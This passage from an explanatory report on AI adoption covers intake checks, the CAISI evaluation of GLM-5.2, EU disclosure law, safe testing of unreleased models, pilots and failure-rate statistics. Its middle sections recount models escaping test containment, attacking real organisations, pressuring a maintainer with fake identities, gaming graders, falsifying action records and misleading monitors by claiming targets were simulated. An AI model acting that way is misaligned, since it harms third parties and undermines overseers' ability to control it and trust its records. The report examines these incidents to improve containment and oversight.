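Third, the insurer checks the developer's documentation for intended uses, known limits, the sources of the training data and the tests the developer ran, including which version it tested. The insurer also notes any gaps. For example, Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

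The security team then scans the files. Some older model formats can run hidden code as soon as someone loads the file, so the team should prefer the safetensors format, which holds only numbers and labels. It should also read any extra code in the download and open everything first on an isolated machine. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had missed. Even a perfect file scanner wouldn't find a *backdoor* in the weights, which is harmful behaviour the model learned in training and shows only when the input contains a particular trigger.

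The fifth check is a baseline test on the insurer's own work. The insurer might take 200 programming tasks that its staff have already finished and count how many the model solves. The test should use the exact version and settings the insurer plans to use later, and the model should have no access to live systems during the test. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

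If the model solves a proportion *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of that result is approximately

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 140 of 200 tasks solved, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, so another model that scores three points higher may be no better. Rare faults are even harder to detect. If the model leaks a password once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 500 tasks has about a 95% chance of showing no leaks. The insurer therefore needs a password filter even if the test shows none.

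Finally, the insurer writes a list of permitted uses. For example, the model may suggest code and write tests in repositories without customer data, but it may not help decide claims or send anything outside the company. The list names the approved version and a person responsible for it. Without the list, programmers can easily come to treat the approval of a coding model as approval for any use.

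### CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

The insurer can supplement its own tests with government ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
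|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: public set of real software problems | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting tools in another programming language; not public | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench: attacks on flaws in a browser engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

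GLM-5.2 was about six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the private one. One possible reason for the difference is that models have seen the public test problems, or similar ones, during training. The two tests also measure different kinds of programming, so this may not be the full explanation. Either way, an insurer that chose GLM-5.2 for its public score could find that it performs much worse than expected on unfamiliar code.

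In the security test most relevant to an adopter, CAISI planted instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to try to hijack GLM-5.2. It chose from 31 publicly known attack methods, and none of the attacks worked. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than the closed US models.

The safeguard results were worse. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of the ten tasks that asked for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. CAISI didn't test copies with the refusals removed, so it treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The evaluation is a good guide to GLM-5.2 as Z.ai published it, but it can't replace a worst-case study.

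The results also depended on the settings. CAISI ran a quantised version on its own servers, because Z.ai appears to serve the same version to its customers, and warned that results from a hosted service might differ. Scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. The insurer's results will probably differ too if its set-up differs from the tested one.

US agencies may soon get such evidence when they review AI models for adoption. NIST has announced an agreement under which CAISI will support AI evaluation when the federal government buys AI.

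### What EU law obliges developers to disclose

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to give documentation to companies that intend to build it into their own AI systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents:

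- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable-use policy and the licence
- the release date and how the developer distributes the model
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the form and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and infrastructure needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it

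These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

The right to documentation has some large gaps. An insurer is entitled to the documentation if it builds its own coding agent around a model, but generally not if it buys an assistant that a vendor has built. Developers of open-source models are exempt if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free licence, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Adopters therefore have the weakest claim to documentation for smaller open models, which often come from developers with few staff to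 write it.

Annex XII also doesn't mention safety-test results, so an insurer that wants to know whether anyone tried hostile fine-tuning will have to ask. Batzolis and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they mapped the EU Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 to the stages of a model's life. The evidence requirements are concentrated around deployment, but developers make the most consequential decisions, such as which data to use, much earlier.

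### Hard cases

A *pretrained model without refusals* still counts as a public base model. The developer should fine-tune it to follow instructions, as a capable user would, and then measure what it can do rather than count refusals. An insurer that adopts such a model has to add its own second round of training after pretraining and can't rely on anyone else's safeguards.

A *hosted model with private weights* also qualifies as public. The developer can rely more on filters and monitoring, at least if customers can't fine-tune the model. The insurer can't hash or scan the weights, so it should get a contract that fixes the version, requires notice of changes and limits what the developer may do with the insurer's data. If only a few selected partners can use the model, it isn't public, and the insurer can't learn much from other people's experience with it.

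The hardest case is a derivative by an unknown author. Suppose a programmer at the insurer finds a version of GLM-5.2 that an anonymous user has fine-tuned for insurance software. Anyone can download it, and it can probably still do most of what the original could, so it fits the definition. But almost none of the evidence about GLM-5.2 applies to it. The author may have removed the refusals or planted a backdoor, and even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. A matching hash would show only that the insurer has the same file the author uploaded.

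EU law is unlikely to help with the derivative. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, and a hobbyist's fine-tuning uses far less. The insurer would usually do better to fine-tune Z.ai's own release.

### What passing this stage allows

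The developer's approval covers one version of a model in one form, so approval for a hosted release doesn't cover publishing the weights. A later version needs its own tests, as Moonshot's jump from 33.3% to 81.0% in about three months shows.

When the same model passes the insurer's intake, the insurer may install the approved version and prepare a limited pilot of the listed uses. It is not yet allowed to connect the model to customer records, let it merge code or offer it to all 2,000 programmers. The 200 baseline tasks had known answers and nobody was relying on the results, so the tasks can't show whether programmers will notice the model's mistakes in their daily work.

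## Testing an unreleased model safely

Testing whether a model can attack computer systems requires letting it try. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI each discovered that models had attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. An approval step before internal use, such as Anthropic's review of its model Mythos Preview, wouldn't have covered these tests, because nobody was using the models for work.

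### Does a model under test count as deployed?

Testing a model doesn't count as deploying it in the ordinary sense. People deploy a model to get something done and test it to learn about the model. When an engineer has a model fix a bug, the company keeps the fix, but when she tests it on 500 hacking puzzles, the company keeps only the score.

The risk from running a model depends on what it can access and whether anyone can undo its actions, not on why it is being run. An agent with internet access during a test may do more damage than a deployed assistant that only suggests code.

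A model's release status doesn't settle the question either. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's incident, was already available to customers. Their version ran with *classifiers*, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block prohibited ones, but the testers ran the model without them. The approval for the public version was therefore little evidence that the version under test was safe.

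Outsiders can't always tell whether a company is testing a model or using it. Three independent reviewers of OpenAI's incident asked whether the models involved were deployed internally or only being tested. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the main one was a research model not intended for production. OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it had trained and used that model.

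So a test isn't a deployment, but it can need an approval of its own.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

In OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, refusals hid what the model could do in biology. Classifiers can also hide abilities, so testers switch them off. The developer needs to know what the model can do to decide how strong the classifiers must be. Testers also give the model tools, long working times and many attempts, because a serious attacker would.

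The same choices make the model more likely to do something outside the test. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join in unauthorised activity when it let them reason for longer. Hard tasks had a similar effect. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board.

To measure a model's full capability, testers have to weaken the refusals and classifiers that limit what it will do. They can usually keep the containment, which limits what the model's actions can reach, unless the test needs something from outside, such as live websites. Poor containment can spoil the measurement, because an agent that finds the answer online hasn't shown that it can work the answer out.

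OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to keep their tests sealed off from the internet. Only AISI deliberately left the connection open.

### OpenAI: a sealed environment that leaked

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known type of software flaw into a working attack. Most of the agents ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers and left out the standing instructions and automatic action review that its customers get. It assumed that the agents couldn't reach the internet or one another. The weak point turned out to be an internal server that the agents could access, which supplied software packages.

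The company had several chances to stop the tests, according to OpenAI's own account:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the package server failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
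- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to stop the test. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

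The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. They also got into accounts on other services and into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

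Wijk and colleagues' account differs from OpenAI's on two points, the first of which is what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. If that is right, hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed the incentive to cheat.

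It is also unclear how reliable the records are. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had falsified the record of some action, though all the cases they found were small experiments. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors read different records from the ones OpenAI gave the reviewers.

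OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could redact non-public information. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed to leave out the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's plans for fixing them. The reviewers couldn't run the research model. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

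### Anthropic: a boundary that wasn't there

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three came from capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had removed the classifiers and monitoring that its released models have, but all three kept their safety training.

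The instructions for each exercise stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The earliest runs took place in April, and nobody had noticed the problem since. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all cyber tests that day and notified the victims on 27 July. It had reached two organisations by then, and neither had detected anything.

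Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials. The research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real.

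In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew much of that judgement because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clues that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

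In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped, but in most reruns the model carried on. The September assessment also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records and that the first search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It has agreed to let METR investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

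The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the episode as a problem with the test supplier, since all four incidents trace back to one partner. The supplier's role explains why the internet was reachable, but not why a model published the package just after writing that doing so might be a real attack.

### AISI: an open connection by choice

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks as testing grounds, with the developers' classifiers off. It allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and that separation held. No technical control kept the agents away from other systems on the internet, and AISI hadn't told them to leave third parties alone because it assumed that models with alignment training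 wouldn't need the instruction.

On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and shut down every run within about an hour. The activity had begun three days earlier. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it.

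The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and only because people were alert.

The software developer Simon Willison was most surprised by the lack of network restrictions. He found the attacks themselves "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were off too. AISI has partly conceded the point, saying it had accepted the risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough as models improved.

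AISI initially wrote that it couldn't be certain when the model understood that its actions were real. Its October analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test as a simulation and was more critical of the model. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

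Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. Newer Claude models behaved better in the follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why. The newer models may be better trained, or they may recognise tests more often. If recognition explains the improvement, good behaviour in a simulation is a poor reason to relax containment in the next real test.

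### The controls adopted afterwards

The first measures were *pauses and restricted access*. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, locked down the research model's weights by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the model two days later. It moved the copies into restricted storage. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal ones. It also halted some riskier training tasks for several weeks, because agents can look for ways out during training as well as during tests.

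Anthropic has asked every outside organisation to accept practices set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), including isolation checks, before testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation. Beforehand, the evaluator also has the model look for a way out of the environment, offline and under close supervision. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access.

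A simple check would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection. It wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where the direct connection was closed and agents used flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI is therefore adding a second, independent layer of network controls, so that one undiscovered flaw shouldn't let an agent out.

A *written scope*, given to the model, lists the targets and actions the test allows. Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a false claim gives the model a reason to treat the real internet as part of the exercise. Scope seems to help with some models. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in reruns that included signs that nobody had authorised the attack. But OpenAI's agents put enormous effort into getting round clear instructions to use only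 one specified flaw.

Evaluators also have to confirm that each task is solvable. In some of AISI's runs, a prompt wrongly implied that the only solution lay outside the permitted scope.

*Live monitoring* replaces reviews that happened afterwards or not at all. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the people on call on 27 June would have had to justify letting the test continue.

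The reasoning that misleads a model can also mislead its monitor. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. For the research model, however, the monitor noticed the harm only because the model had written about it. Evaluators should check actions both with and without the model's reasoning, and keep network logs where the agent can't alter them.

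Anthropic's practices don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. Selected partners can use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for their own work, and Anthropic was still writing rules for these partners at the end of August.

### What approval a test should need

Most tests don't need separate approval. For example, a model that answers multiple-choice biology questions without tools can do little harm, so a general permission is enough. A test should require its own approval when the model can take actions and either its safeguards are reduced or it has any route, even an indirect one, to real systems.

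A clean record from earlier tests is weak evidence of safety at that gate. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run had that risk, a rehearsal of 1,000 runs would have only a 4% chance of producing a harmful run. The actual risk varied greatly between exercises, so a rehearsal on easy tasks would be even less likely to produce one.

The approver should instead see a short written plan that covers:

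- the exact version of the model, the safeguards to be switched off and why the test needs them off
- the systems the agent may touch, and the result of a fresh attempt to reach anything else from inside the environment
- evidence that the tasks have solutions within the permitted scope
- limits on the number of agents, their working time and any contact between them
- who is watching, and which events stop the test without further discussion

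Both the team that wants the results and someone responsible for security should approve the plan, and the security approver should have the authority to refuse. When an outside company runs the test, the plan should name one person who has personally checked the network, since Anthropic and Irregular each had reason to think the environment was sealed.

One approval can cover a series of similar runs, but it should lapse when a more capable model arrives or an incident stops the test. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the package server, and agents were back on the internet a day later. The restart should have required a new approval from someone who knew about the message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet understand the board's significance.

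## The limited pilot: what limits it and what it can show

In a limited pilot, people use a model for their real work and rely on some of the results. The pilot can show whether they notice the model's mistakes, but it can also cause harm, so the organisation needs to set limits before anyone starts.

### Setting the limits

Besides limits on users, time, data, permissions and decisions, a pilot needs conditions for stopping. For its coding agent, the insurer might write down the following:

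- forty named programmers, who can't pass their access to colleagues
- eight weeks, after which access ends automatically
- one code repository, without customer records
- permission to read code and propose changes, but not to merge them or use the internet
- internal software only, so that no claim, premium or letter to a customer depends on the agent's work
- an immediate stop if a password appears in the output, if the agent tries to get round a blocked permission, or if programmers have to reverse more changes than before the pilot

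A strict limit on one part of the pilot doesn't make up for a loose limit on another. For example, choosing a harmless repository does little good if any programmer can connect a different one. Software should enforce the limits where it can, because an access token that expires after eight weeks is more reliable than a calendar reminder to revoke access.

The insurer should also name one person who can stop the pilot without calling a meeting. After a month of useful work, a team can easily explain away a warning, much as the people on call at OpenAI let the ExploitGym tests continue after a security alert.

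Developers can run pilots too. The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) lists a baseline practice for frontier models of deploying them in limited, experimental environments to study their effects before considering full deployment. It describes such gradual release as an emerging and less-explored safeguard.

### Arrangements that resemble a pilot

People use "pilot" for several arrangements that produce different evidence.

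| Arrangement | Who uses the model | Does its output take effect? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Its promoters, on tasks they chose | No | That the model can do a task at least once |
| Shadow run | Nobody; the model receives real cases alongside the existing process | No | How often the model errs on real cases |
| Limited pilot | A few staff, in their own work | Yes, within limits set in advance | How well people and the model work together |
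| Percentage rollout | A small share of a product's users | Yes, usually with all the product's functions | How users' reactions differ between two versions |
| Early access | Selected outside organisations | Yes, within each organisation's own limits | Uses and faults that the partners notice and report |

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a shadow run as one in which "the AI decides, nothing is executed". For example, an insurer could let a model decide last month's claims and compare its answers with the staff's. Anthropic did something similar when it replayed a week of real prompts from its internal coding agents before letting its engineers use Mythos Preview widely.

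Shadow running is safe and cheap, but it works better for single decisions than for agents. A claim has one answer to compare, whereas a coding agent's second step depends on the result of its first, so a replay soon departs from what would have happened in real use. A shadow run also can't show whether staff would have caught the model's errors, because no one relied on the output.

In a *percentage rollout*, a developer gives a new version to a small share of its users, often without asking them. If it compares their reactions with those of other users, this is called an A/B test. Users picked at random resemble the rest of the developer's customers more closely than forty volunteers usually would. However, a percentage rollout limits only the number of users, which can still be very large. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,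 so a trial on 1% of them would have reached five million people.

Project Glasswing is an example of early access. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking skills and instead offered it to partners that maintain important software. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that a few dozen organisations took part, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the terms restricted its use to cybersecurity.

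Anthropic limited who could use the model and for what purpose, mainly to give defenders a head start rather than to find out whether everyone should have it. Each partner still had to decide which of its own systems the model could access, so a careful partner would have run its own limited pilot.

### Where the rules are lighter

The Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators expect a bank to validate a model before first using it, but they accept exceptions, for instance when the business need is urgent. In such cases, they advise the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

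These measures resemble a pilot, but the bank still has to finish validating the model. The regulators suggest further analysis whenever a bank extends a model beyond its original application, so limited use for one purpose doesn't clear the model for another. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that wants to pilot a coding agent can apply the same reasoning but can't cite the exception as permission.

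US federal agencies have an explicit exemption for pilots. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment and monitoring for harm. An agency can run a pilot without meeting all of them on four conditions:

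- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may go forward, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- Where possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The memorandum was still in use in the second half of 2026. The White House listed it in June without any replacement. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that on 27 August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies on how to apply the memorandum's high-impact category. The exemption has mattered more since April 2026, when the deadline passed for agencies to document the minimum practices. They must now stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply, unless it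 is an exempt pilot or the chief AI officer has granted a waiver.

The exemption depends on a pilot's size, not on what is at stake for each person, and it sets no maximum number of people or months. An agency could try a model on 300 disability claims and qualify, even though a wrongful refusal would hurt each claimant as much as it would after a rollout. The right to opt out would protect those claimants best, but the agency only has to offer it where possible.

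Many tools never need the exemption because agencies decide they aren't high-impact. OPM advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally falls outside the high-impact category if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will probably affect who gets the job anyway.

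OPM's argument holds only if officials genuinely review the summaries, and a pilot is a good time to test whether they do. The agency could plant errors in some summaries and count how many the officials catch.

### Meta's rule for percentage rollouts

Meta has a written rule for its controlled deployments (percentage rollouts). If the model is reasonably likely to be more capable than earlier ones in areas of catastrophic risk, Meta first carries out a preliminary assessment. If that assessment shows a materially higher risk than earlier ones did, Meta adds sufficient safeguards before starting the deployment.

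This order is sensible because a percentage rollout may give millions of people a model before the full assessment is complete. But the word "materially" leaves room for small increases that add up over many releases. The rule also covers only catastrophic risks, so an update that changed a chatbot's personality without making it more capable could go straight to a trial. Outsiders learn what a trial found only when Meta publishes its report on the wider release.

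### PilotGate: judging the scale that comes next

Neither the federal exemption nor Meta's rule specifies what a pilot must show before an organisation expands it. In November 2026, Srivastava, of Johns Hopkins University, proposed a method for deciding whether to expand a pilot, along with software called PilotGate.

PilotGate evaluates a use of AI at a particular *scope*, which includes the system's authority, how closely people review it, the people affected, the volume of cases and any limits on transactions. For example, a refund tool might recommend refunds to a clerk, issue each refund after a clerk approves it, or issue refunds up to a cap without approval. PilotGate treats these as three separate proposals.

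For each proposal, the organisation decides what the tool may do in a pilot, whether the pilot is worth its cost, and finally whether to expand. Expansion requires both an acceptable residual risk and evidence that the tool creates value. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, an assistant that answers staff questions performs well and staff adopt it, but it fails because it loses about $162,000 a year.

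The second decision can rule out a pilot that sounds reasonable. Srivastava considers a $140,000 pilot of the tool that carries out approved refunds. At the planned scale, the tool would still be too risky even if every required control worked, so no pilot result could justify expanding its use. PilotGate therefore recommends redesigning the proposal before spending the money.

The method's most useful rule limits which evidence from the pilot an organisation may use to support the rollout. Pilot evidence never counts towards a rollout that has looser review or gives the tool more authority. It can count towards a rollout with up to six times the pilot's volume, but only if someone has stated, justified and evaluated the assumption that it still applies at the higher volume. Tests of controls expire after 180 days.

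Srivastava shows why this matters with an invented refund system. The expected loss in a year is

*L* = *N* × *q* × (1 − *d*) × *l*

where *N* is the number of refunds, *q* is the share that are unsafe, *d* is the share of unsafe refunds that the controls stop, and *l* is the loss from each one that gets through. In this case, 1% of refunds are unsafe, each costs $200, and the company will tolerate a loss of $300,000 a year. Its staff can review 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see.

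| | Pilot | Proposed rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds a day | 300 | 1,644 |
| Expected yearly loss without controls | $219,000 | $1,200,120 |
| Share of unsafe refunds that controls must stop | 0% | 75% |
| Share that reviewers would stop | 85% | 31% |
| Expected yearly loss with review | $32,850 | $827,820 |

During the pilot, the reviewers can read every refund and stop 85% of the unsafe ones, which is above the required 75%. That result would not hold after the rollout, because the same staff could read only 600 of the 1,644 daily refunds and would stop just 31% of the unsafe ones. The company would need capacity for 1,451 reviews a day, or it could limit the system to about 920 refunds a day.

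This is why PilotGate counts evidence for a control only if it applies to the proposed scope. The best evidence comes from *seeded attempts*, which are unsafe cases that testers plant among the real ones. If reviewers catch all 59 planted cases, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of such cases. Waiting for unsafe cases to occur naturally takes much longer. If 1% of refunds are unsafe, the company would need 7,211 refunds to have a 95% chance of seeing 59 unsafe ones.

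The most profitable option can also fail the check. In the example, automated checks that send suspicious refunds to staff have the highest net value, about $2.0 million a year, but their expected loss is 11% above the company's limit. Capping refunds at 1,400 a day would bring the loss within the limit and reduce the net value by about $300,000.

All of Srivastava's business cases are synthetic, and he describes the thresholds as prototype policy that needs field validation. The software passes its 279 tests, which shows that it follows the rules but not that the rules lead to good decisions. PilotGate also relies on the company's own figures for the share of unsafe refunds and the loss from each. If each unsafe refund cost $100 instead of $200, the most profitable option would pass without a cap.

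A company also can't easily test its reviewers at 1,644 refunds a day before anyone has approved that volume. It could expand in steps and repeat the seeded attempts at each step. It could also give reviewers a full-size queue for a week while the old process still decided every refund. The second method would show whether the reviewers could keep up, but it might not count under PilotGate, which allows only live evidence.

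### What a clean pilot proves

If a pilot ends without any failures, the failure rate could be zero, or it could be low enough that none happened to occur during the pilot. A short calculation gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result.

Let *p* be the chance of failure in each task and *n* the number of tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make a clean pilot only 5% likely:

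(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Srivastava uses the same reasoning for his seeded attempts and cites a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

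Suppose 200 staff each give an assistant 20 tasks a day for 30 working days, and all 200 × 20 × 30 = 120,000 tasks run without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/120,000, or 1 in 40,000. If the organisation gives the assistant to 20,000 staff who also run 20 tasks a day each, they will run 400,000 tasks a day. A failure rate of 1 in 40,000 would then produce ten failures a day.

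The bound means that a pilot with no failures can't rule out ten failures a day with 95% confidence, though the true rate may be far lower. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. Ten clumsy emails a day would hardly matter, but leaking ten medical records a day would do serious harm.

Lengthening the pilot lowers the bound slowly, since doubling the number of tasks only halves it. Lowering it to one failure a day among 20,000 staff would take 1.2 million tasks without a failure, or 300 working days for 200 staff. For rare and serious failures, the organisation will usually do better to plant dangerous cases and to limit the damage that any one failure can do.

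The insurer's smaller pilot proves less. Its forty programmers run 32,000 tasks in eight weeks, so if there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10,700. At that rate, a rollout to 2,000 programmers would produce 150 failures in its first eight weeks.

### Which assumptions fail at rollout

The rule of three assumes that the tasks are independent, that later tasks will resemble those in the pilot and that someone would have noticed any failure. A rollout weakens all these assumptions, mostly in ways that make the pilot look too good.

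Tasks from one person tend to be alike, since a programmer who works on billing keeps asking about billing. Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering by calculating an effective sample size:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of tasks per person and *r* measures how similar one person's tasks are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In the 200-person pilot, *m* is 600. Even if *r* is 0.01, the 120,000 tasks provide about as much information as 17,000 independent ones. The bound rises from 1 in 40,000 to roughly 1 in 5,700, or 70 failures a day among 20,000 staff.

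The people and the work also change after the pilot. Volunteers are often keen and careful, and may have had training that the organisation won't give to everyone. The insurer kept customer records out of its pilot, so it ran no tasks in which the agent could have leaked one. For that failure *n* is zero, and the pilot gives no upper bound on its rate. The same applies to failures in merging code if the agent gains permission to merge only after the rollout.

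Human review may be weaker or absent after the full rollout. If forty programmers read every proposed change during the pilot, it measures the combined failures of the agent and its reviewers. With 2,000 programmers under pressure to work faster, the reviewers may skim. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture used that word because of cuts. A pilot with careful reviewers would give such an agency little evidence about what happens without them.

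An outsider also has little reason to plant instructions for an agent that forty people use, but more reason once the agent serves the whole company. The rate of attacks seen in the pilot won't hold after rollout, so the insurer should hire testers to attack the agent.

Finally, the rule assumes that every failure is recorded, but a pilot's records contain only the failures that somebody noticed. If people notice a share *s* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). If they notice one in ten, the 120,000-task pilot supports a bound of 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 40,000. If they can't notice a failure at all, the pilot can't bound its rate, however many tasks it includes.

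### GPT-4o: a trial that measured the wrong thing

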